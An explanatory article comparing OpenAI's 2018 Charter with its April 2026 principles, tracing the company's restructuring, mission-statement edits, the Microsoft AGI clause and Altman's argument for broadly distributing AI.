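# OpenAI's five principles of April 2026 and its 2018 Charter

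## OpenAI from the 2018 Charter to April 2026

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. It has published two short statements of the principles it intends to follow. The OpenAI Charter dates from April 2018, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit research lab. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026 under the name of the chief executive, Sam Altman, lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. OpenAI has not withdrawn the Charter, though much of the press took the new text as a replacement.

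Both documents start from OpenAI's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In the Charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition covers what a system can do in the economy and leaves aside whether it thinks or feels. It is also loose, since OpenAI doesn't specify in the Charter who would decide when a system has met it. The mission does not require OpenAI to build AGI itself. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Greg Brockman, a co-founder and now the company's president, as once saying "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

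Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. Altman uses the word in 2026, but it does not appear in the Charter. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It is very expensive, and its cost explains much of what happened to OpenAI as an organization.

### The nonprofit and its Charter

Altman, Brockman, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the machine-learning researcher Ilya Sutskever and several others launched OpenAI in December 2015. In the announcement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit that would advance AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders thought nobody could predict when human-level AI might come within reach, and they wanted a leading lab to exist by then that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. OpenAI would strongly encourage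 its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Musk, Altman, Amazon Web Services and other backers pledged $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years.

That expectation did not last. Musk left the board in February 2018, and according to OpenAI, he told the staff that he supported them in finding their own way to raise billions of dollars. That December he wrote to them that even several hundred million would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." OpenAI released that email during its dispute with Musk, so it is hardly a neutral selection, but in 2019 the company had already given much the same reason for needing investors.

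OpenAI published the Charter between Musk's departure and his email, presenting it as the strategy it had refined over two years with feedback from many people inside and outside the organization. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director and later a co-founder of its rival Anthropic, explained its purpose more fully to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) said that the Charter governed how OpenAI approached its mission and the broader community. He attached the full text and argued that it should be easier and more acceptable for private companies in general to commit publicly to standards that fit the technology's impact. So OpenAI meant the Charter partly as an example to others. OpenAI also used the Charter to announce two changes from its 2015 announcement. It now expected to need "substantial resources"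 and to publish less of its research as safety and security concerns grew.

The 2018 Charter has four headings. Under "broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promises to use any influence it gains over AGI for the good of all, and says its primary duty is to humanity. "Long-term safety" covers safety research and the stop-and-assist clause, a promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. Under "technical leadership", OpenAI argues that it has to work at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence over how AGI affects society. Under "cooperative orientation", it commits to working with other institutions and providing public goods, such as published research.

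### From capped profits to a public benefit corporation

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud compute, staff and supercomputers. To raise the money, it made OpenAI LP what it called a "capped-profit" company, in which investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in. The cap for the first round was 100 times, so someone who invested $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. Everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

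The Charter gained contractual force in the process. OpenAI LP's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the Charter's aims, and every investor and employee signed an agreement that this obligation came first, even if it cost them their whole financial stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold such stakes, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The company then had around 100 employees and planned to focus on new technology, "not commercial products".

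The journalist Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office for *MIT Technology Review*. According to The Next Web's (2020) summary of her article, she found that OpenAI's conduct in private did not match what it professed in public.

OpenAI received funding on the scale it had sought. Microsoft first invested $1 billion in 2019, and its total reached more than $13 billion by 2024, according to *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* by the management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim. In return, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*, Microsoft reportedly had a claim on roughly 49% of OpenAI's profits, though it had no seat on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had planned to leave products for later, but after releasing ChatGPT in November 2022 it became a consumer company with hundreds of millions of users.

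A year after that, the nonprofit's board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Although the nonprofit had full control of the company on paper, the board could not keep him out, and he returned in less than a week. Two of the directors who had dismissed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats when he returned, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

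Late in 2024 OpenAI raised another $6.6 billion. Ebrahim writes that the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional business with ordinary shares and no caps on profit. The conversion took effect on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who attached conditions. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Ebrahim points out that the directors decide how to weigh the two and what to report about the company's benefits and harms.

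OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the ownership at closing:

| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, worth about $130 billion |
| Microsoft | roughly 27% |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% |

The Foundation has far more power over the company than its 26% stake suggests, because it appoints every member of OpenAI Group's board and can replace them at any time. Its power to appoint directors is exclusive, but its power to remove them is not, according to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that has pressed OpenAI to keep to its charitable purpose. Ebrahim seems wrong to write that the nonprofit has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control, because he is counting shares, which do not determine who appoints the board.

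His other objection, that the Foundation's directors are largely supervising themselves, is harder to answer. Seven of the eight, including Altman, also took seats on the board of the company that the Foundation is supposed to oversee. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release, and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. OpenAI promised to move a second director to the same observer role within a year.

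The conversion also changed who gains if OpenAI becomes enormously profitable. The nonprofit had once been due everything above the caps on investors' returns. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that the caps are gone and all shareholders now hold ordinary equity that grows in proportion. In partial compensation, the Foundation received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company. The chair of OpenAI's board, Bret Taylor (2025), defended the deal in *Built to benefit everyone*. He wrote that the stake made the Foundation one of the best-resourced philanthropic organizations ever, and announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health and to "AI resilience", meaning defenses against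 AI's risks. Whether the nonprofit got a good deal depends on how likely one thinks it is that profits would have run far past the old caps. If AGI is as valuable as OpenAI has always said, the nonprofit gave up a claim to very large profits.

### The word "safely"

American charities file a yearly tax return, Form 990, on which they must briefly describe their mission. The Internal Revenue Service can use that description to judge whether an organization should keep its tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), compares OpenAI's descriptions year by year from 2016 to 2024.

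In the 2016 form, OpenAI said it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to share its plans and capabilities openly. It dropped the passage about openness in 2018, the year of the Charter. In 2021 it changed its stated aim from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying it itself. In 2022 it added the word "safely", in a sentence about building AI that "safely benefits humanity", and it kept that wording in 2023. For 2024 it cut the statement to one sentence, which says that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Altman signed the 2024 form on 17 November 2025, three weeks after the restructuring.

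Ebrahim noticed the deletion and took it as an explicit signal that OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), published in *Fortune*, reported his criticism but wrongly said that "safely" had appeared in every previous filing, when it had appeared in two. The older forms all mentioned "safe AI", so the 2024 statement is the first with no reference to safety.

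Still, the deleted word is weak evidence that OpenAI had changed its views. The sentence it kept is nearly word for word the mission in the Charter, which it had been using since 2018. The phrase "safely benefits humanity" also remains later in the same form, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, in the part that describes the year's work. Ebrahim argues more convincingly that a board will be hard to hold to account for safety if the mission does not mention it, although the attorneys general's conditions partly fill that gap. The 2024 edit also removed the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which is better evidence of how the company had changed. By the time Altman signed the form, OpenAI had ordinary shareholders, who expected a return.

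### The post of 26 April 2026

Altman published *Our principles* on a Sunday. He opens with a choice between two futures, one in which a small handful of companies control superintelligence and one in which people hold power in a decentralized way. He then restates the mission and lists the five principles, which in plain words come to this:

1. Democratization: OpenAI will resist the concentration of power in a few hands, and wants democratic processes, rather than AI labs alone, to settle the key decisions about AI.
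2. Empowerment: people should have capable AI tools and wide freedom in how they use them, within limits that keep harm down.
3. Universal prosperity: everyone should share in the wealth that AI creates, which will take a great deal of cheap computing power and perhaps new economic models.
4. Resilience: OpenAI will work with governments, other companies and society at large to defend against the dangers that AI introduces.
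5. Adaptability: OpenAI will change its positions as it learns, and will be open about when, how and why it does so.

The next day a federal court in Oakland, California, began to hear Musk's case against the company, a date inferred from PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) summarizes Musk's claim, in a suit filed in 2024, that Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft had betrayed the nonprofit mission. OpenAI's lawyers replied that nobody had ever promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk wanted to hold back a competitor of his own AI company, xAI. Three weeks later the court dismissed his claims because he had filed them too late. Altman's post restates the commitment to humanity that Musk accused him of abandoning, but it does not mention the lawsuit, and Altman may or may not have chosen the date with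 the trial in mind.

In the Charter, OpenAI had worried that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race". By April 2026, its main rivals also included Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Jack Clark, who had presented the Charter to Congress, was one of Anthropic's co-founders.

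## What the two documents say, clause by clause

The Charter is a little over 400 words long, and the principles are about 1,100. Altman never mentions the Charter in the newer text, so readers have to compare the two to see what OpenAI changed. "Widened" here means that the 2026 text is broader in scope, which doesn't always make it a firmer promise.

| The Charter (2018) | The principles (2026) | Result |
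|---|---|---|
| Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | The same mission | Kept |
| AGI means systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | No definition | Omitted |
| Helping others to build safe AGI also fulfills the mission | Nothing equivalent | Omitted |
| Avoid enabling uses that harm humanity | Minimize harm, including local harms and corrosive effects on society | Widened |
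| Avoid enabling uses that unduly concentrate power | Resist the concentration of power; settle key decisions democratically | Widened |
| Primary fiduciary duty to humanity | Nothing equivalent | Omitted |
| Minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders | Nothing equivalent | Omitted |
| Do the research required to make AGI safe, and spread it through the field | Make safe systems and continue work on alignment | Weakened |
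| Stop competing with, and assist, a safety-conscious project close to AGI | An expectation of periods of collaboration before proceeding | Omitted |
| Stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities | Nothing equivalent | Omitted |
| Cooperate with research and policy institutions | Work with governments, companies and society | Widened |
| Provide public goods, at first by publishing most research | Nothing on publishing; help to secure open-source software | Weakened |

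The Charter's fiduciary duty, promise about conflicts of interest and stop-and-assist clause all limited what OpenAI or its investors could do. None of the three appears in the 2026 principles. Their omission doesn't cancel the Charter, and whether it still binds OpenAI is partly a legal question. But OpenAI uses the principles as its current statement. It wrote that "five core principles" guide its work when it introduced its public policy agenda in June 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

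### What became of the Charter's promises

Altman kept the mission from the 2018 Charter but cut the definition of AGI from the middle of the sentence. He also uses "truly general AI" and "superintelligence" without defining them. He may have stopped finding the term AGI helpful. In August 2025 he called it "not a super useful term", as The Decoder reported. A few months later he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would define what that meant when the time came. The principles contain no test to replace the Charter's definition, which was loose but which outsiders could examine and dispute. An economist could at least try to work out whether AI systems outperform people at most paid work.

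Altman also dropped OpenAI's statement that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. His stated goal is now to put truly general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". OpenAI could have met the older goal by helping a competitor succeed, but the newer one requires products, and Altman writes that OpenAI needs to build them.

In the Charter, OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary must by law put another person's interests first. OpenAI added that it would "always diligently act to minimize conflicts of interest" that could get in the way of broad benefit. Both promises were easier to make in 2018, when OpenAI had no shareholders, than after the 2025 restructuring. The Charter mentions the large resources OpenAI would need and the danger of conflicts of interest in the same sentence. In the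 2026 principles, Altman presents heavy spending as a way of carrying out the mission. He concedes that it looks "weird" for OpenAI to buy huge amounts of compute while its revenue is relatively small, and says it does so because it believes in universal prosperity.

Concentration of power gets much more attention in the 2026 principles than in the Charter. OpenAI gave it half a sentence in the Charter, promising to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Altman makes it the subject of his first principle and extends the concern to AI companies, which he thinks should not make the key decisions alone. But the Charter's wording is easier to apply to a particular case. Suppose a government wanted to use OpenAI's models to track its political opponents. Under the Charter, one could ask whether OpenAI was enabling a use that unduly concentrates power. Altman promises to "resist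 the potential of this technology to consolidate power", and OpenAI could argue that it was keeping this promise by giving everyone else ChatGPT, even if it sold its models to that government. The sale might still break his separate promise to minimize harm.

The commitment to safety research is weaker in the 2026 principles. In 2018 OpenAI committed to "doing the research required to make AGI safe" and to getting other developers to adopt it. "Required" sets a high bar, because the work isn't finished until AGI is safe. Altman gives the subject one sentence, saying that OpenAI needs to make safe systems and "continue to do great work on technical alignment", which is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He doesn't mention adoption by other developers. A good part of the post does address safety in a broader sense, mostly under resilience, where Altman discusses how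 society as a whole copes with more capable AI.

The 2026 principles omit the Charter's clause on technical leadership, but this probably means very little. By 2026 OpenAI hardly needed to argue for working at the cutting edge, and Altman described the company as "a much larger force in the world" than it had been a few years before.

Altman lists more partners than the Charter did. The Charter named research and policy institutions and a "global community" working on AGI's challenges, and Altman adds governments, international agencies and other companies. He doesn't mention publishing research. In 2018 OpenAI already expected to publish less, but it also thought that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. Altman does promise that the company will be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but his post leaves out half of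 the Charter's main points without mentioning the Charter.

### What is new in 2026

The words "user" and "product" don't appear in the Charter, which OpenAI wrote more than four years before it released ChatGPT. Altman wants to give users "very broad latitude" and as much autonomy as OpenAI reasonably can. He says OpenAI will err on the side of caution while the risks are uncertain and relax its constraints as evidence comes in, so users should expect new abilities to be tightly restricted at first.

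Infrastructure is new too. The Charter mentions only that OpenAI would need "substantial resources" for its own mission. Altman wants to build "huge amounts of AI infrastructure" so that everybody can use AI cheaply, and he defends three business decisions as serving that goal: buying compute far ahead of revenue, bringing more of the supply chain inside the company, and pushing for data centers around the world. The Charter does not tie the mission to any particular business plan.

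Altman adds that governments "may need to consider new economic models" so that everyone can share in the value AI creates, but he doesn't name any. In the 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to use its own influence for the benefit of all and asked nothing of governments on this point, so part of the job of spreading the benefits has moved to governments.

Under resilience, Altman asks for defenses that no single lab could provide. One of his examples is a very capable model that makes it easier to create a new pathogen, for which he proposes "pathogen-agnostic countermeasures", meaning protections that work against any germ, including a new one. The other is cybersecurity, where he wants to use AI models quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure, and to train them to help everyone write safer code. The OpenAI Foundation is to pay for a significant part of this work. Altman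 calls the approach an expansion of iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing successively stronger systems so that it and society can learn from each one before the next. In the Charter, OpenAI worried about having enough time for safety precautions before AGI arrived, but it did not discuss how hospitals, software maintainers or anyone else outside the field should prepare.

Altman is also open about trade-offs between his principles. He can imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", meaning it would give users less freedom to keep society safer. The Charter does not discuss what OpenAI would do if two of its commitments clashed. OpenAI wrote that the Charter would guide it throughout AGI's development, whereas the new principles are provisional, since the fifth is a promise to keep revising. That is more honest about how companies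 behave, but it makes the other four a little less dependable, because Altman has said that OpenAI may set part of one aside.

### Counting words

"AGI" appears 12 times in the Charter and twice in the principles, once in the mission and once in the phrase "other AGI efforts". "Commit" or "committed" appears five times in the Charter and once in the principles. The principles are more than twice as long as the Charter, so the drop in frequency is even steeper: "AGI" goes from about one word in 35 to one in 550. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reports that the Charter's text has stayed the same since at least March 2019, so later edits do not affect these counts.

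The less frequent use of "AGI" in the 2026 principles is weak evidence about what OpenAI wants to build. Altman writes "superintelligence" once, "truly general AI" once, and otherwise mostly "AI", which suits a text about products that people already use. He had said he disliked the term "AGI", so he would write this way whatever his plans were.

A company can make a promise without the word "commit". Altman makes one when he writes that OpenAI "will resist" the consolidation of power, as OpenAI did in 2018 when it wrote that it "will actively cooperate" with other institutions. It is therefore more useful to look at what each "commit" applies to than to count them. The Charter uses "commit" or "committed" five times. The first introduces the whole list of principles, and the other four apply to using OpenAI's influence for the benefit of all, doing safety research, assisting a rival instead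 of competing with it, and providing public goods. Altman widened one of these four, weakened two and left out the promise to assist a rival. His only "committed" applies to "doing our part to make the future better than the past", and it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that OpenAI had broken that commitment.

### "Commit" and "expect"

The stop-and-assist clause is the most unusual promise in the Charter, and its closest counterpart in the principles is one sentence under resilience. In 2018 OpenAI wrote that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". In 2026 Altman wrote, "We expect there will be periods where we need to collaborate". OpenAI would work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to make sure it had "sufficiently solved" serious alignment,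 safety or societal problems before going further.

OpenAI could keep the 2018 promise to stop competing without anyone's permission. To assist the other project, it would need that project's consent, and it planned to work out the specifics in case-by-case agreements. The collaboration in the 2026 principles also requires another party to agree, so if a government or a rival lab declined, OpenAI could truthfully say that it had been willing. But Altman has dropped the condition that the other project be value-aligned and safety-conscious, so OpenAI would find it harder to refuse to work with a rival for not meeting its standards.

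A rival's progress triggers the Charter's promise. The Charter gives a typical condition, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which is unusually precise for a corporate statement. Altman gives no probability or date. His trigger is a serious unsolved problem, which OpenAI itself would apparently have to recognize. His version has the advantage that it could apply while OpenAI is in the lead, when the most dangerous system is most likely to be its own. The Charter's clause applies only when OpenAI is behind, so a lab that stays ahead can honor it without ever slowing down.

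OpenAI would also give up far more under the Charter, because it would abandon its own attempt and help a competitor finish first. The 2026 sentence would let it keep its project and continue once it had dealt with the problem. The words "before proceeding further with our work" imply a pause, though Altman does not explicitly say that OpenAI will pause. He also does not specify who would judge whether a problem was sufficiently solved. Seven months later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* was still proposing "a starting point for shared AI safety standards", so the standards for such a judgment were at an early stage.

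Altman expects OpenAI to collaborate with others before proceeding, but he doesn't promise that it will. If it never does, he will have been wrong about the future, but he won't have broken a commitment. OpenAI used both kinds of wording in its 2018 Charter, where it was "committed" to providing public goods and, in the next sentence, said it would "expect" safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Altman's phrase "need to" does add some weight, because if a period of the kind he describes arrived and OpenAI went ahead alone, it would be ignoring what its own chief executive had called a need.

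The Charter's clause is also imprecise. OpenAI wrote only that its example "might be" a typical condition, and the clause depends on the Charter's loose definition of AGI. Still, the 2026 sentence is clearly a weaker promise, though it covers situations that the Charter missed. It is a separate commitment from stop-and-assist, because OpenAI could follow both. It could pause with others over a safety problem while it was ahead, and stand aside for a careful rival if it fell behind.

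### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

Altman left out the definition of AGI on 26 April. Large sums had once depended on that definition under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but it lost most of its importance there the next day, when the two companies announced new terms.

The arrangement began with Microsoft's first $1 billion investment. In the announcement, which Brockman wrote, OpenAI (2019) explained that building a product to cover its costs would mean changing its focus, so it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercializing them. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could license any given technology but did not have to, and would not do so where that went against the mission.

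In the same announcement he described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one human, like a combination of Curie, Turing and Bach. That is a much harder test than the Charter's, since most paid work doesn't require world-class expertise. But the 36-page contract, which became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit, defines AGI in almost exactly the Charter's words, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

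By November 2023, according to VentureBeat, OpenAI was stating on its website that the nonprofit's six-member board would determine when it had attained AGI. Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms would cover earlier systems but not AGI. OpenAI wrote that Microsoft had agreed to leave AGI, and decisions about how to govern it, to the nonprofit and humanity. This made the Charter's duty to humanity a contract term. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was unusual to reserve such a specific decision for a board, though he saw no legal obstacle. He thought there could be a "big dispute" if OpenAI was sincere about its nonprofit mission.

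Microsoft had good reason to want a stricter test, and it seems to have got one in 2023. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported on an undisclosed agreement from that year. As Willison quotes the report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to a test much like the Charter's, so a system would have had to pass both. OpenAI needed systems able to earn the money, but would not necessarily have had to earn it first. The company was then making losses, however, and expected no annual profit before 2029. Under this test, Microsoft stood to lose its rights only once OpenAI had the means to pay its early investors in full.

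The two companies removed the heart of the clause in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. More importantly, OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft's rights to its models and products would run through 2032 and would include models built after AGI. Three significant things still depended on AGI:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the exclusive right of its cloud service, Azure, to host the interface through which developers use OpenAI's models
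- the share of revenue that OpenAI paid to Microsoft
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first

The clause was originally meant to keep AGI out of Microsoft's commercial reach. It stopped doing that six months before April 2026, the date Willison treats as its end.

In a joint statement of 27 February 2026, published by OpenAI (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved had not changed. Two months later they ended the exclusivity, and OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that it could now serve all its products through any cloud provider. Foley's *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud services. OpenAI would keep paying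 Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) put the share at 20% and said the phrase about technology progress appeared to refer to the AGI clause. Willison read the phrase the same way.

OpenAI did not mention AGI or the expert panel in its April announcement, or explain what would happen to Microsoft's rights to the research methods. Those rights may still depend on AGI until 2030, but the revenue share and Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models no longer depend on it.

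## OpenAI's argument for the principles

The Charter is mostly about who builds AGI and how carefully they do it, while the 2026 principles are mostly about who gets to use it. Altman has an argument for this change, although he doesn't set it out in order, and OpenAI had been assembling it in public since at least 2023. Pieced together from *Our principles* and a few later statements, it goes roughly like this:

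1. AI will give enormous power to whoever has it. Altman expects it to "dwarf what people could do with steam engines or electricity".
2. Either a handful of companies will hold that power by controlling superintelligence, or people at large will hold it.
3. It is much better, and also safer, for people at large to hold it.
4. Putting general AI in as many hands as possible will bring that about.
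5. So AI has to be available to everyone, cheap enough to use heavily, and open enough that people can pursue their own aims with it.
6. A technology this powerful will bring new dangers as it spreads, and no lab can deal with them alone. So society has to build defenses along the way, which takes time.
7. Nobody can predict how this will go, so OpenAI has to change the plan as evidence arrives.

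The appeal of this argument is that nobody has to find a trustworthy owner for superintelligence. If one company had the only such system, everyone else would depend on the good intentions of that company and of whoever ran it next. A careful company would be better than a reckless one, but outsiders would be just as dependent on it. If hundreds of millions of people have capable AI, a misjudgment by any one of them can do less damage, and the others have tools to respond with. A reader who distrusts Altman therefore has more reason to accept the argument than one who trusts him.

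### How the five principles fit together

Democratization is the goal of the whole argument, and it includes decisions that individual access can't settle. Someone with an excellent AI assistant still has no say in whether a lab trains a more dangerous model, so Altman asks for democratic processes as well as access. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) lists governments, workers, civil society and the public among those who should shape AI's future.

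Empowerment matters because access to a very restricted system is of little use. If the public version of a model refused most difficult requests while the lab's own staff used an unrestricted one, the lab would still have most of the power even though nearly everyone had access to AI.

The principle of universal prosperity concerns cost. In *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman (2025) imagined that 10 gigawatts of computing capacity, about what ten large nuclear reactors could power, might be enough to find a cure for cancer or to tutor every student on earth. With too little compute, somebody would have to choose between them. He gave this as a reason to build more, but scarcity would also give power to whoever rations compute, because they would decide whose problems AI works on.

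Resilience and adaptability are meant to help society withstand wide access to AI, but they can also restrict that access. Altman can imagine trading empowerment for resilience, and this might happen first in cybersecurity. Suppose a new model is very good at finding security flaws in software. A hospital could use it to repair its systems, but criminals could also use it to break into them. OpenAI might give the model to vetted defenders first and release it to everyone else after the defenders had fixed the worst flaws. OpenAI's June 2026 policy agenda supports something similar, which it calls "trusted access" to AI tools for cyber defense.

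In the meantime, OpenAI and the people it had approved would have the strongest tools, which is a small version of the concentration that Altman wants to avoid. He speaks of "periods", so he evidently means this to be temporary, but he doesn't say how long a period could last. He is "quite confident" that universal prosperity will stay important, but gives no such assurance about empowerment.

Democratization can also limit empowerment. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 blog post, Altman wanted users to have a lot of freedom within "broad bounds society has to decide on". If voters chose narrow bounds, OpenAI couldn't both respect their decision and give users wide latitude.

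### From 2023 to the "ring of power"

Most of the argument was already in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), where OpenAI said it wanted the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance to be shared fairly. It predicted that democratized access would lead to "decentralized power", among other benefits. It hoped that the world's institutions would agree on very wide limits for AI and leave individual users a lot of discretion within them. It also preferred a gradual transition to AGI over a sudden one, so that people could work out what they wanted while the stakes were still fairly low.

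But in 2023 OpenAI wrote much more about restraints on itself. It cited the stop-and-assist clause, the cap on investors' returns and the nonprofit's power to override commercial interests as reasons to expect it to behave well. It also called for independent audits before releases, and suggested that the most advanced labs might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the compute used to train new models. In the 2026 principles, Altman kept the argument for spreading AI widely but left out all of these measures, and with them most of the reasons OpenAI had given to trust it.

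Altman explained part of the change in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. The founders had first imagined that OpenAI would create AI and use it to benefit the world. Altman now thought that OpenAI would create AI and "other people will use it" to make things that benefit everyone. The Charter's promise about OpenAI's own influence fits the founders' original idea, but users' access and freedom matter far more when users produce the benefits.

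Altman's view of the danger changed as well. In 2023 OpenAI worried about an autocratic regime gaining a decisive lead in superintelligence. In *Three Observations*, posted in February 2025, Altman favored "trending more towards individual empowerment" because the other likely path he could see was authoritarian governments using AI for mass surveillance. By June 2025 he was warning against concentration in any "person, company, or country". In the opening of the 2026 principles, he warns that a handful of companies might hold power. This is a stranger warning from the head of an AI company, since OpenAI is an obvious candidate to be one of them.

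That spring OpenAI also addressed the economic side of the argument in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which offered policy ideas for sharing prosperity and building resilient institutions. OpenAI received more than 400 responses.

Altman made his most personal version of the argument in a blog post on 10 April 2026, sixteen days before he published the principles. Early that morning, someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at his house. It bounced off and hurt nobody. A few days before, *The New Yorker* had published a critical profile of him, saying in the headline that he might control our future and asking whether he could be trusted. He responded to both that afternoon. According to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*, he called prosperity for everyone and "empowering all people" moral obligations, and wrote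 that the world "deserves huge amounts of AI".

He then compared the struggle over AGI to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*, which lets its owner dominate others and corrupts almost everyone who touches it, including people who mean well. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes his clarification that the ring is "the totalizing philosophy" of wanting to be the one who controls AGI, not AGI itself. He proposed sharing the technology so that nobody would have the ring. The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* quotes him on two obvious ways to do this: "individual empowerment" and making sure that the democratic system stays in control. These correspond closely to the first two principles.

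The comparison also supports the third step of the argument, because if the wish to control AGI makes people behave badly, choosing a better person to control it won't help much. Altman's evidence was his own experience of what he called "Shakespearean drama" between AI companies. He was proud of refusing to give Musk the unilateral control over OpenAI that Musk had wanted, and he admitted that he had handled his conflict with the old board badly.

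The blog post is better evidence for the origin of the democratization principle than for the reason OpenAI now puts less emphasis on AGI. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took it as a clue to that reason, but someone who compares control of AGI to the ring of power must think AGI matters a great deal. The post also fits poorly with the stop-and-assist clause, because if OpenAI's help left a rival in sole control of AGI, even a careful rival would hold the power that the post compares to the ring.

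### What OpenAI added after April

OpenAI applied the principles within six weeks, in its policy agenda of 3 June. The agenda supports state laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers of the most advanced models to report on catastrophic risks. OpenAI also wants Congress to pass a law that would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, test the most capable models and would override state rules on the same risks. For workers, it is considering public wealth funds and benefits that people keep when they change jobs. The agenda has main headings for safety, resilience and infrastructure, but none for democratization or empowerment, which are harder to turn into legislation.

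Five days later, Altman and Pachocki (2026) published the fullest version of the argument in *Built for broad benefit*. They described a third phase for OpenAI, after research and products, in which its main task was to make advanced AI abundant, affordable and easy to use. They set three goals: an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth with widely shared gains, and "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth.

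Altman and Pachocki's most important addition was a safety argument for distributing power broadly. They called this "the safer future" because more of the world could then help build defenses. A year earlier, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman had proposed solving the alignment problem first and "then" making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He and Pachocki still insisted on alignment and human control, but on this view spreading AI helps make the world safe, so OpenAI has a reason to start before it has solved alignment. However, they also wanted an international organization that could help slow AI development when safety fell behind.

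Altman defended this position in an August interview with the podcaster David Senra, reported in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). He worried both that AI might escape human control and that a few people might control it. He thought fear of AI escaping control could lead to control by a few, because frightened people might decide to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". SiliconANGLE took this as a rejection of government regulation, which is hard to reconcile with the laws OpenAI had endorsed in June. But the interview does show that Altman was more anxious at the time to avoid control by a few people than AI escaping human control.

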